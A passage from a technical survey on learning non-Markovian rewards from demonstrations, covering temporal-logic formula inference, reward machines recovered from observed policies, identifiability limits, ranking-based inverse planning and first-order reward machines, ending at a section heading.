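| eventually x₀ | x₀ | x₀ |

Fahim and colleagues conclude, from what they call preliminary results, that their formulas are closer to the true ones. None of their ten formulas is equivalent to the true one. In five tests, their formula is equivalent to the one from the modified MaxSAT method, so much of the improvement over the original MaxSAT method comes from the list of required propositions. The new method was also slower in nearly every test, taking up to 73 seconds.

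The first row shows why a formula close to the true one can still be a poor reward. The true rule is to switch the air conditioning (AC) on after the room has been hot and occupied. The learned formula requires only that the room be occupied whenever the AC is on, so a controller that never switches the AC on satisfies it, even if the room stays hot and occupied.

The preference for small formulas probably contributes to this, since the learned rule has four subformulas and the true one has seven. Besides allowing for errors within traces, Fahim and colleagues let the formula misclassify up to a quarter of the traces in this test. With that much tolerance, a short formula can pass even if it omits part of the rule.

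### Real-valued signals

A proposition such as "hot" depends on a threshold that the formula doesn't show. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the numbers in the formula and adds time limits to the operators, as in "always, from 0 to 10 seconds, speed < 1 m/s". Bathie and colleagues note that researchers in control and robotics prefer STL to LTL for this reason. Some methods fit the numbers in a formula after a person has chosen its structure, and others search for the structure as well. Applications include ventilators in intensive care and the diagnosis of heart problems from electrocardiograms.

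Good traces alone do not determine the thresholds, just as they do not determine the formula. If no recorded car exceeded 40 km/h, "always speed < c" fits for every c above 40. One remedy is to choose the tightest value that fits the data. Chou and colleagues object that tightness may not be the most informative measure when the demonstrator has a goal. For example, the drivers may have kept to 40 km/h or less because of a speed limit, or because the road was too short to go faster.

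STL can also rank demonstrations when the formula is already known. In 2021, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis scored imperfect demonstrations with STL formulas and learned a reward from the ranking. Their score was robustness, which Li and colleagues had used directly as a reward. Suppose a robot must always stay more than 2 metres from people, and its closest distances in three demonstrations are 3.5, 2.4 and 1.6 metres. Subtracting 2 from each distance gives robustness values of 1.5, 0.4 and −0.4, so the third demonstration ranks last and a learner can give it less weight.

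When a formula has several conditions, the ranking depends on the choice of units. If the robot must also stay below 1 m/s, robustness is the smaller of a margin in metres and a margin in metres per second. Measuring distance in centimetres would multiply the distance margin by 100 and could change the order of the demonstrations, so someone has to decide what speed margin counts as equal to a one-metre distance margin.

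## Recovering reward machines from observed policies

Suppose a robot repeatedly patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. On a normal round it goes from room B to room C, but if it starts its shift in room B, it goes to room A first. An observer who can't see the robot's reward or its stage in the patrol can still tell from these two moves that the robot keeps track of where it has been.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers a reward machine from such differences. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks progress through a task and assigns rewards to its transitions. Unlike the automata that DISS infers, it can describe a patrol that never finishes.

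### The same place, a different action

The demonstrator knows the current node u of its reward machine and picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s, u). It maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it usually takes good actions but sometimes worse ones. The observer sees the state, the action and one label per state, such as the room the robot is in.

Shehab and colleagues describe what such an observer could learn at best as a prefix tree policy. It gives the probability of each action in state s after a sequence of labels σ:

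π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ*(u₀, σ))

Here δ*(u₀, σ) is the node the machine reaches from its initial node u₀ after reading σ. The left side contains only observable quantities, and the right side expresses them in terms of the hidden node. A prefix tree policy of depth 6 covers all sequences of up to six labels.

For a patrolling robot that is now in room B, four of these sequences look like this:

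| Labels so far | Next room in the task | What the robot does in room B |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | heads for A |
| A, B | C | heads for C |
| A, B, C, B | D | heads for D |
| A, B, C, D, A, B | C | heads for C |

If the action probabilities in the same state differ after two histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. This lemma follows from the equation, which gives only one set of probabilities for each combination of state and node. The first three rows of the table therefore need three different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call a pair of histories that differ in this way a negative example.

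The second and fourth histories produce the same behaviour and, in this task, lead to the same node. The behaviour alone does not prove that they do, because two different nodes can produce identical behaviour. This ambiguity causes trouble in the block-stacking task below.

### From pairs of histories to a machine

A SAT solver then searches for a machine that separates the two histories in every negative example. For each node i, label k and node j, a Boolean variable records whether label k moves the machine from i to j, so four nodes and four labels need 64 variables. Two constraints ensure that each label leads from each node to exactly one node. For every negative example, a further constraint requires the two histories to end at different nodes when traced from the initial node.

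To write the last constraint, the program stores the transitions for each label k as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if k leads from node i to node j. Multiplying the matrices for the labels in a history gives the node where the history ends.

As in the search for the smallest formula, the program starts with one node and adds more until the solver finds a solution. A one-node machine sends every history to the same node, so a single negative example rules it out, just as bad traces or a comparison with random behaviour ruled out the formula "true".

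Up to this point, the method needs only behaviour that depends on the state and the node of some machine. The last step, which assigns rewards to the transitions, also requires the transition probabilities and an optimal demonstrator.

The program copies the observed action probabilities into the product of the environment and the learned machine, and solves an ordinary IRL problem there. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward under which a given policy is optimal for this kind of demonstrator. Without its time index, and with a weight of 1 on the bonus for randomness, it is

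r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

where ν can be any function of the state. In the product, ν depends on the state and the node. The reward machine adds a restriction, because its reward may depend only on the current node and the next label. The program therefore has to find a ν that makes the right side take this form. With 16 states, four nodes and four actions, this gives at most 256 linear equations, with 64 unknown values of ν and 16 unknown rewards. Most policies would have no solution at all, so the restriction rules out many rewards that unrestricted IRL would allow.

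### How long the histories have to be

A machine that explains all histories of up to six labels might fail on the seventh. Shehab and colleagues prove that beyond a certain depth this can no longer happen. If the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u_max nodes, a sufficient depth is

|S| · u_max²

The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side. Each step has a state, a node of the true machine and a node of the learned machine, so there are at most |S| · u_max · u_max different combinations. A longer history must contain some combination twice. Removing the steps between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Repeating this brings the history's length within the bound.

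Now suppose the learned machine fits every negative example up to the bound but fails on a longer pair. The two histories end in the same state with different action probabilities, yet the learned machine puts them in the same node. Cutting out repeated situations shortens both histories without changing the state, the true node or the learned node that each one ends in. The action probabilities therefore still differ, and the histories still share a node in the learned machine. The shortened pair is then a negative example within the bound that the learned machine doesn't fit, which contradicts the assumption.

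For the patrol task on a grid of 4 × 4 cells, the bound on depth is 16 × 4² = 256, but a depth of 6 was enough in practice. There are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, ways to fill in the transitions of a four-node machine with four labels, and only six of them fitted the data. All six were the true machine, differing only in how its three later nodes were named.

| Task | States | Depth used | Negative examples | Solver time | Result |
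|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s | true machine |
| Patrol, repeated labels kept | 16 | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 s | true machine |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s | true machine |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s | true machine |
| Stack blocks, avoid one arrangement | 60 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 s | smaller machine |

The first two rows differ by an assumption called non-stuttering: if a label has just moved the machine into a node, repeating that label leaves it there. The histories A, A, A, B and A, B then count as the same history, which removes 96% of the negative examples. The solver runs about nine times faster, and the time needed to write the constraints falls far more. The assumption suits tasks where the length of each stage doesn't matter. It excludes rules such as "stay in room A for three steps", because the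 machine cannot count steps that carry the same label.

The hallway increases the depth needed even though the grid is smaller, because the robot now has to produce the labels A, H, B, H, C instead of A, B, C to reach the last stage. How much history an observer needs therefore depends on the map as well as the task. The theorem's 256-step depth is useful mainly as a guarantee that some finite depth is enough, since nobody could list all histories of that length.

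### When success and failure look alike

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem than a slow solver. Three coloured blocks stand on three piles, and the robot has to build one arrangement and then another without passing through a bad one. Once it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the bad arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and nothing after that. The true reward machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for failure.

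The robot's actions don't affect its reward in the success and failure nodes, so a demonstrator with a bonus for randomness picks actions uniformly at random in both. A history that ends in success never forms a negative example with one that ends in failure, so the solver doesn't have to assign them to different nodes. The smallest machine that fits has three nodes, with success and failure merged into one.

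When Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted the data at depth 8. They conclude that recovering the true machine would require a deeper policy. A deeper policy might rule out some of these machines, but it cannot rule out all except the true one. The three-node machine fits at every depth because the behaviour after success is always identical to the behaviour after failure. Adding a fourth node that no history reaches gives a machine that also fits, wherever the labels lead from that node. Even with non-stuttering, each of the four labels can either loop on the unused node or lead to the merged one, which gives at least 2⁴ = 16 different machines.

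This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. The three-node machine can still reward the robot for success, because its rewards are attached to transitions. Shehab and colleagues used a discount of 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of 100 on arrival. A machine that gives a reward of 100 for the final arrangement, 0.2 for the bad one and nothing afterwards leads to the same behaviour as the true machine.

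The two machines lead to different behavior when the discount changes. Suppose a new robot uses a discount of 0.5, with the bad arrangement one step away and the final one five steps away. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth only 2 on arrival.

| Machine | Bad arrangement now | Final arrangement four steps later |
|---|---|---|
| True, four nodes | 0.2 | 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125 |
| Learned, three nodes | 0.2 | 100 × 0.5⁴ = 6.25 |

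Under the true reward, this robot should take the 0.2, while the learned reward sends it on to the final arrangement.

The merged node also makes the machine less useful to people. A supervisor who reads only the current node cannot tell a finished job from a ruined one, and nobody can add an instruction such as "call for help after a failure" without first splitting the node. Many ordinary tasks have this problem. The key-and-door machine, for example, has a "done" node and a "failed" node, and the episode is over in both. An observer can tell them apart only if the demonstrator acts differently afterwards, as when a robot returns to its charger after a success.

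### What behaviour can identify

Even when the nodes are right, behaviour does not fix the rewards on the transitions. In the patrol task the true machine pays 1 when the robot reaches room D at the end of a round. The potential-based change that IRL cannot detect also works here, with one free number for each node. If these numbers are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the four stages in order, the machine in the right-hand column has the same optimal policy:

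| Event | True reward | Policy-equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Room A, first stage | 0 | 0.2475 |
| Room B, second stage | 0 | 0.2450 |
| Room C, third stage | 0 | 0.2425 |
| Room D, fourth stage | 1 | 0.2500 |
| Each step without progress | 0 | 0 to −0.0075, depending on the stage |

A reader might conclude from the second machine that the robot's owner cares about every room and dislikes delay, but would conclude from the first that only complete rounds count. The robot's behaviour supports both conclusions equally. The restriction to nodes and labels removes many candidates, but it leaves both of these machines.

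Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when such ambiguity matters. For two common models of a demonstrator that acts well but with some randomness, they prove that all compatible rewards rank all policies in the same order, as long as the environment and discount stay the same. An optimal demonstrator reveals less, because it shows which behaviour is best but usually not how the alternatives compare.

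The guarantee no longer holds when the environment or the discount changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so no behaviour distinguishes them. If the first outcome's probability later rises to 90%, the averages become 1 and 1.8. Skalse and Abate measure how far two rewards disagree on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that after any change to the transition probabilities, however small, some of the compatible rewards disagree by 1. The same holds for any change to the discount, except in environments where actions have no effect.

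These are worst cases over rewards of any form. A reward machine allows fewer rewards, which protects against some changes but not all. The two patrol rewards in the table remain equivalent if the robot starts to slip more often, because the free numbers cancel along every route. They stop being equivalent under a new discount, as the two block-stacking machines did.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about potentials to continuous states and actions. Demonstrations from more environments can help, as they did in the blocks world with scenes of different sizes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that demonstrations from several environments can guarantee transfer without identifying the whole reward, if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent.

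Shehab and colleagues' guarantee is modest in this light, but other methods have none. According to *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), a Bayesian method that Topper and colleagues published in 2024 also infers reward machines from expert behaviour, but it has no guarantee about which machines it can tell apart.

### Recordings instead of a policy

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the exact probability of every action after every history. Real observers have only recordings and must estimate these probabilities by counting. Two estimates almost never agree exactly, so a program that checks for exact equality would treat nearly every pair of histories as a negative example.

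Shehab and colleagues accept a pair only if the difference is unlikely to be an accident. For two histories that end in the same state, let d be the sum of the absolute differences between their estimated action probabilities. If the recordings contain n₁ and n₂ visits to that state after the two histories, and there are k actions, the program accepts the pair when

(2ᵏ − 2) · ( exp(−n₁d²/8) + exp(−n₂d²/8) ) ≤ α

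for a chosen error level α. With four actions, equally many visits after both histories and α = 0.05, this requires the following amounts of data:

| Total difference d | Visits needed after each history |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 317 |
| 0.2 | 1,266 |

Detecting a difference in behaviour that is half as large takes four times as much data, so memory that changes the demonstrator's behaviour only slightly is hard to detect, especially since long histories are already rare.

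The next table shows how many reward machines fitted simulated demonstrations of the block-stacking tasks, each 20 steps long. The count includes each machine twice, because two of its nodes can swap names, so 2 means that only one distinct machine fitted.

| Demonstrations | Three arrangements in order | Two arrangements, one to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | not tested | 40 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 4 | not tested |
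| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

In the second task, increasing the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million did not rule out either of the two remaining machines. One is the three-node machine with success and failure merged. In the other, passing through the bad arrangement after building the first one has no lasting effect, so the robot can still finish the task. Ruling out this second machine would require seeing how the demonstrator behaves when it returns to the first arrangement after visiting the bad one. It seldom returns within 20 steps because it moves at random after the bad arrangement.

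Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most reward-learning methods pick one reward that fits the data, as an engineer might pick one of the machines here, without estimating the loss if that choice is wrong. They propose choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. Here that means going around the bad arrangement, because the detour wastes a few moves if the arrangement is harmless, while the shortcut fails the whole task if it isn't. The engineer can also use the size of the worst-case loss to judge whether the data are good enough for the intended use. Their algorithm covers a narrower problem, estimating how strongly the reward favours one given policy over another.

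Some accepted pairs will still be wrong, and one wrong pair can leave the SAT solver without a solution. Shehab and colleagues therefore switch to a MaxSAT solver, which is allowed to violate some of the negative examples. They tested this on a simulated two-joint arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. The data consisted of a million runs in a space that they divided into 17.4 million states. Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the accepted pairs were wrong, and the SAT solver found no machine. The MaxSAT solver found two machines, not counting renamed copies. The same two remained when Shehab and colleagues used the true machine to remove the wrong pairs, so the errors had not affected the result. However, the data were not enough to determine which of the two was correct.

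The only test with real animals used 200 recordings, each 22 steps long, of thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 positions. With a limit of two nodes, the method found a single machine, which switches from one node to the other when the mouse reaches the water. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that thirsty mice first look for water and then explore or go home. The test is fairly easy, though, because two nodes and three labels allow at most 64 machines.

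The learned rewards explained little of what the mice did. The distance between the observed policy and the policy produced by the learned reward was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a policy that picks actions at random. Allowing a third node did not improve the fit. About 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero, and Shehab and colleagues had to raise these to 0.05 before taking logarithms. Mice also have no reason to follow the assumed model of behaviour, and Skalse and Abate prove that small departures from such a model can matter. For one standard model of a noisy demonstrator, the learned reward is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the model's sole error is in how noisy the demonstrator is. The step that finds the nodes makes weaker assumptions, and it did give a sensible result for the mice.

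### Learning the labels as well

In all these tests, the program was given labels for the states, such as which cells belonged to room A or which position held the water. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this requirement. The observer sees only states and action probabilities, and has to infer both the labels and the reward machine.

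The lemma still applies, with sequences of states in place of sequences of labels. The SAT problem gets additional variables that assign one label to each state, and each state acts on the machine through that label. A depth of |S| · u_max² is sufficient by the same argument. The observer does not need to know the number of labels, since at most |S| labels can be useful.

On the 4 × 4 grid, a policy of depth 9 was enough to recover both the patrol machine and the division of the cells into four rooms. The solver returned 36 solutions, which differ only in how they name the later nodes (six ways) and the labels (six ways). The method also worked when the rooms had irregular shapes. The labels have no meaning beyond their role in the machine, so a person still has to recognise that one group of cells is, say, the kitchen.

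The computation required rises steeply because there are many more sequences of states than of labels. At depth 9 the patrol task has about 414 million negative examples, taking up almost 25 GB, so Shehab and colleagues gave the solver only a random sample of them. Most of the negative examples are redundant, because a longer history that leaves the true machine in the node it had already reached cannot rule out any candidate.

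Their remedy is to choose which histories to extend:

1. The program solves the problem at a small depth and collects the machines that still fit.
2. It takes a sample of these machines and searches for pairs of slightly longer histories that end in the same state.
3. It prefers pairs on which the sample is evenly split, with half the machines putting the two histories in the same node and half in different nodes.
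4. It asks for the demonstrator's action probabilities after the best 250 pairs. If the probabilities differ, the pair becomes a new negative example and rules out every machine that had put the two histories together.
5. It solves the problem again with the new examples and moves on to histories that are one step longer.

A good pair can eliminate half of the candidates at once, but if the behaviour is the same, the pair eliminates none.

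| Patrol task | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
| Depth reached | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Mean total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

The program started from 1,152 candidates at depth 6. By depth 13, 29 of 30 trials had reached the correct answer when it compared 200 machines at a time, and 25 of 30 had when it used 100. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average. The program spent most of the time in the last column solving the initial problem at depth 6, so better choices of histories would not make the method much faster.

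In a second task, the robot had to carry goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. More than 150,000 solutions fitted at the starting depth of 3, and the program kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100 machines, all 15 trials reached the correct answer by depth 12. Random pairs had made almost no progress by depth 20.

These results assume that the program can look up exact action probabilities after any history. This is realistic if the demonstrator is software, but a person would have to walk each requested route and then choose an action, many times. At 80 repetitions per history, enough to detect only large differences in behaviour, testing 250 pairs of histories would take 40,000 walks for each additional step of depth. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation, not a complete practical method, and leave finite data to future work.

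The block-stacking problem also affects their stopping rule. The program stops when a single machine remains, apart from renaming, which would never happen in the task with the bad arrangement and a limit of four nodes. They suggest stopping as soon as all the remaining machines are policy-equivalent, which would solve this, but they have not yet implemented this test.

### When the reward is visible

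In most earlier work on learning reward machines, the learner observes the reward signal directly. This makes the block-stacking task easy, because the learner receives 1, 1, 1 after a success and 0, 0, 0 after a failure. It can therefore distinguish the two nodes within a step, regardless of how the robot behaves.

The learner can also run its own experiments. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) use L*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton by querying its outputs for chosen inputs. In their example, an agent finds a treasure map, hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller, receiving rewards of 10, 70, 95 and 180 for these events. If it goes to the jeweller straight after finding the map, it gets 10 for the map and 0 for the visit. To answer a query from L*, the agent has to produce the requested events in order,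 which can take several attempts because its actions sometimes fail. It then exploits the reward machine it has learned until it receives a reward that contradicts the machine, at which point it resumes querying.

Noise is the main difficulty in this setting. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) consider an agent that sells ore at a price that varies daily. A method designed for exact rewards either finds no machine that fits or keeps adding nodes to explain the prices. Their method gives each transition a range of rewards and accepts any observed reward within a set distance of the average. It needs that distance in advance, for example from a sensor's specifications, and the noise must not hide the differences between transitions.

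All these methods need a source of rewards, which usually means that someone has already programmed the task. They are useful when an agent can collect rewards without knowing the rule behind them. An observer who has only another agent's behaviour cannot collect those rewards.

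## Rewards that are both relational and history-dependent

Expressing a rule such as "bring every red block down before any blue one" requires both variables for objects and memory of earlier steps. The reward trees from the blocks world lack the memory, and reward machines lack the variables.

### Quantifiers over objects, operators over time

First-order temporal logic has both. If down(X) means that block X is on the floor, the rule about red and blue blocks is

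∀X ∀Y ( red(X) ∧ blue(Y) → (¬down(Y) until down(X)) )

First-order temporal logic can express the rule "for every red block X and every blue block Y, Y stays up until X has come down." *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) defines a trace for this logic as a fixed set of objects together with the relations that hold among them at each step.

A program can easily check such a formula against one recorded demonstration by trying every pair of blocks. It is harder to determine whether one formula implies another on all traces, of any length and with any number of objects. The maximum-entropy search for temporal formulas used such implications to skip candidates, but for full first-order temporal logic, no algorithm can always determine whether an implication holds.

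First-order logic is already undecidable without time, but adding time also makes some of its easy fragments undecidable or very hard to decide. *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (2025) shows this for formulas with a single variable, equality and phrases such as "the red block". If the same objects exist at every step, no algorithm can decide which of these formulas are true on all finite traces. If new objects may appear over time, an algorithm exists, but the problem is Ackermann-hard, so its worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

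*Monodic Temporal Resolution* credits Ian Hodkinson and his coauthors with the breakthrough that made part of the logic manageable. In their monodic fragment, a temporal operator may apply only to a formula with at most one free variable, meaning a variable whose quantifier stands outside that formula. The rule above breaks this restriction, because both X and Y reach into the "until". A monodic version is

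¬∃Y ( blue(Y) ∧ down(Y) ) until ∀X ( red(X) → down(X) )

In the monodic version, no blue block is on the floor until all the red ones are. The two versions agree if there is at least one blue block and blocks stay on the floor once they are there. If a red block can leave the floor, the monodic version is stricter, because it requires all the red blocks to be on the floor at the same moment. Some rules cannot be rewritten this way. For example, "A robot must return a tool to whichever robot lent it" requires tracking a pair of robots over time.

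*Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* points out that even the monodic fragment is undecidable unless its first-order part is also restricted. Artale and colleagues study restrictions that make it decidable, such as allowing at most two variables in a monodic formula. Deciding whether some finite trace satisfies such a formula can still take memory exponential in the formula's length.

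The simpler way out is to fix the set of objects and ground the formula. The result is an ordinary LTL formula, so SAT solvers and automata work again, but it grows with the scene:

| Blocks | Propositions for "down" | "Until" clauses, one per red–blue pair | Sets of propositions that could be true at one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 red, 3 blue | 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 7 red, 8 blue | 15 | 56 | 32,768 |

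The lifted formula is the same in both rows. Relations between two objects make the growth worse.

Results obtained by grounding also hold only for the number of objects used. Given four blocks, a solver would treat "four blocks are clear" and "all blocks are clear" as the same formula. This is a reason for a learner to ground a formula when checking it but keep the lifted version as its result.

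### Ranking the states of a plan

Xie and colleagues' method, Maximum Entropy Inverse Planning (MEIP), learns a function g that gives each state a number, so that the numbers rise as a demonstration proceeds. The inputs to g are first-order concepts such as "the number of blocks on the floor", which apply to any number of objects. MEIP accounts for history by scoring whole plans, which are sequences of states, rather than by using temporal formulas.

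That score is Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. For a plan with m states,

τ = 2 / (m(m − 1)) · Σ d(earlier state, later state)

where the sum runs over all pairs of states. The value of d is +1 if g is higher for the later state, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are equal. Since there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It lies between −1 and 1.

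Take a plan with four states whose values under g are 1, 3, 2 and 4:

| Step | Value of g | Comparisons with earlier states | Contribution to τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 2 | +1, −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1, +1, +1 | 3/6 |

Five pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The last column splits this total into a reward for each step. The third state earns nothing because a state with a higher value came before it. If the second state had had the value 1.5, the third would have earned 2/6. The reward for a state thus depends on the states before it, which makes it non-Markovian. (One equation in the paper gives the step reward the opposite sign, which would pay an agent for going backwards. The table follows the paper's definition of τ.)

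Maximum-entropy IRL makes a trajectory's probability depend on its total of feature rewards. MEIP uses τ in place of that total:

P(ζ) ∝ P₀(ζ) · exp( λ τ(ζ) )

Here P₀(ζ) is the product of the transition probabilities along the plan ζ. With λ = 3, a perfectly ordered plan is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the plan in the table if both have the same P₀.

Xie and colleagues then drop λ, arguing that the weights inside g make it unnecessary. This is not true with the exact τ, because doubling g doesn't change any of the comparisons. Without λ, a perfectly ordered plan is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a completely reversed one, which is a weak preference for a careful demonstrator. The problem doesn't show up in the tests because the planner there looks for the plan with the highest score.

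### Fitting the ranking and choosing its concepts

For a given set of concepts, the method divides the range of each concept into intervals and fits a line on each, joined at the ends. This allows g to rise until an agent has picked up four pieces of clay and fall if it takes a fifth. To find the weights, the program repeats two steps:

1. It generates plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many plans and keeps a running value for each branch of possible choices. In one of the tests, the search ran for 3,000 iterations and the program then drew five plans.
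2. It adjusts the weights so that g rises along the demonstrations and does not rise along the generated plans. Because τ jumps whenever two states swap order, it has no useful gradient, so Xie and colleagues use a ranking support vector machine. This asks for a margin of at least 1 between two states and charges a penalty for each shortfall.

As the generated plans become more like the demonstrations, the two demands in step 2 conflict, and the penalties determine the trade-off between them. The number of pairs also grows with the square of a plan's length. To limit this, the method compares only states from the same planning problem, although all the problems share one set of weights.

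An outer loop chooses from concepts that a small grammar generates from the given predicates and functions, using "for all", "there exists", counts, maxima, minima and averages. The program groups the concepts by the number of predicates they contain and discards any whose value never changes between the states it compares. Starting with the simplest group, it repeatedly adds the concept that most widens the gap in τ between the demonstrations and the generated plans. When the best remaining gain falls below a threshold, the program moves on to the next group. A more complex concept replaces a simpler one that covers the same information.

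Each trial of a concept requires another run of the inner loop, so trying every combination would be infeasible. The search therefore adds one concept at a time and can miss two concepts that help only together.

### A slip, a ritual and a shirt

The first test used the slip example, in which an agent chooses between an action that always leads through a bad state and one that has probability p of trapping it in another. The demonstrations came from an environment with p = 0.1. At p = 0.3, the MEIP agent still took the risky action, as it should, while the maximum-entropy IRL agent went through the bad state. Xie and colleagues found that the difference between the methods was insignificant below p = 0.24 and that neither learned anything meaningful above p = 0.85.

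The trade-off in the slip example still partly applies to MEIP, because an agent averages τ over the possible outcomes. Suppose g ranks both bad states below the start, and every plan has three states. Going through the bad state to the goal gives τ = 1/3. The risky action gives 1 if it succeeds and −2/3 if the agent gets stuck, which averages 1 − 5p/3. The agent would then switch to the bad route once p exceeds 0.4, whereas an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying "¬b until g" never would. The reported range extends further, so MEIP presumably learned a different ranking or used plans of a different length.

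In the second test, a newcomer named Alex watches a tribe's chief perform a three-stage ritual. The chief takes all the torches from stage 1, one or three bamboos from stage 2, and four pieces of clay from stage 3. Each stage had five of each object in the demonstrations and six at test time. Both MEIP and maximum-entropy IRL found the right concepts and handled the extra objects. But every demonstration had five torches, so "all the torches" and "five torches" fit equally well. The choice between them must have come from the concept language and the fitting procedure.

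Both methods had a τ of 100% when the environment enforced the order of the stages. When the agents could enter the stages in any order, only MEIP kept to the chief's order, with an average τ of 96.03%. A single swap of neighbouring stages would lower a plan's τ to 33%, so nearly all of MEIP's plans were in the right order.

The third test was folding clothes in a simulator. People supplied 15 folding sequences, each following their own habits. The program described a garment as polygons with edges and corners, and could use relations such as "parallel" and features such as the neck or a logo. Each action was a fold along a line. There were too many possible lines to try them all, so the search favoured folds similar to the demonstrated ones. Xie and colleagues show pictures of successful folds on garments with different numbers of edges, but don't report a success rate.

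All three tests gave MEIP the symbols and a model of each action's effects. The numerical comparisons were only with maximum-entropy IRL, whose Markovian reward cannot represent a preference for one order of stages unless the state records that order. These comparisons therefore show that MEIP can learn an order, but not how it would compare with a method that learns temporal formulas.

### What an order leaves out

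A ranking can penalize lava but cannot forbid it, whereas the formula "always ¬lava" is false for any plan that enters lava. Suppose a plan has ten states in perfect order, except that the fifth is lava, which g ranks lowest. Four of the 45 pairs are then in the wrong order, and τ falls to 0.82. If the plan has 100 states and the fifth is lava, four of 4,950 pairs are wrong, and τ is 0.998. The penalty also depends on when the plan enters lava, because lava at the second step would put only one pair in the wrong order.

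Conditional duties cause a different problem, because the ranking penalises steps in the wrong order but not steps left out. A robot that has been in water must dry off before it recharges, so g might rank water below drying tiles and drying tiles below chargers. A robot that goes straight from the water to the charger still gets τ = 1, because its two states are in the right order. This could not matter in the ritual, because the environment's rules required Alex to visit every stage. A designer could add "is wet" to the state and let g use it, but then the state itself would record the history.

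Returning to an earlier state is also difficult to reward. If a robot goes from room A to room B and back, the two comparisons between A and B are +1 and −1 in some order (or both 0), and the comparison of A with itself is 0. The total is 0 for every g, so no ranking can encourage a patrol. However, a ranking gives an agent some guidance at every step and can express that one unfinished plan is better than another, which a formula that is only true or false cannot.

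### Quantifiers on the edges of a reward machine

A reward machine can express prohibitions, conditional duties and patrols. Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, make it relational by writing first-order formulas on its edges. Their agent moves around a grid of numbered, coloured checkpoints. For the task "visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal", the first-order reward machine (FORM) is

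| Node | Formula on the edge | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| start | ∀X yellow(X) | yellow done |
| yellow done | ∃X blue(X) | blue done |
| blue done | goal | accepted |

The atom yellow(X) is true when the agent stands on the yellow checkpoint X. Under the usual meaning of "for all", the first formula would require the agent to stand on every yellow checkpoint at once. A FORM therefore stores everything the agent observes in a buffer, which it empties when it moves to a new node. A "for all" formula becomes true when the buffer contains every instance, while a "there exists" formula depends only on the latest observation.

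An ordinary reward machine needs a node for each set of yellow checkpoints the agent might have visited, which is 4 nodes for two checkpoints and 64 for six. A FORM needs only two nodes in either case, one until the agent has visited them all and one afterwards, because a buffer records the visits. To act well, the agent still needs one bit per yellow checkpoint in its state, so six checkpoints still give 64 combinations. But the machine is smaller, which makes it easier to learn and read, and it stays the same when the number of checkpoints changes.

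The language is also narrower than first-order temporal logic. Each quantifier applies to a single predicate, so an edge can require a yellow checkpoint and a large one, but not a checkpoint that is both, unless someone supplies a predicate for "large and yellow". No variable carries over between edges, so the machine cannot require an agent to deliver the same box it picked up. It can express the rule about red and blue blocks, given predicates for "red and down" and "blue and down". One edge leads onwards once every red block has been down, and another leads to failure if a blue block comes down before then.

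### Learning a FORM from successes and failures

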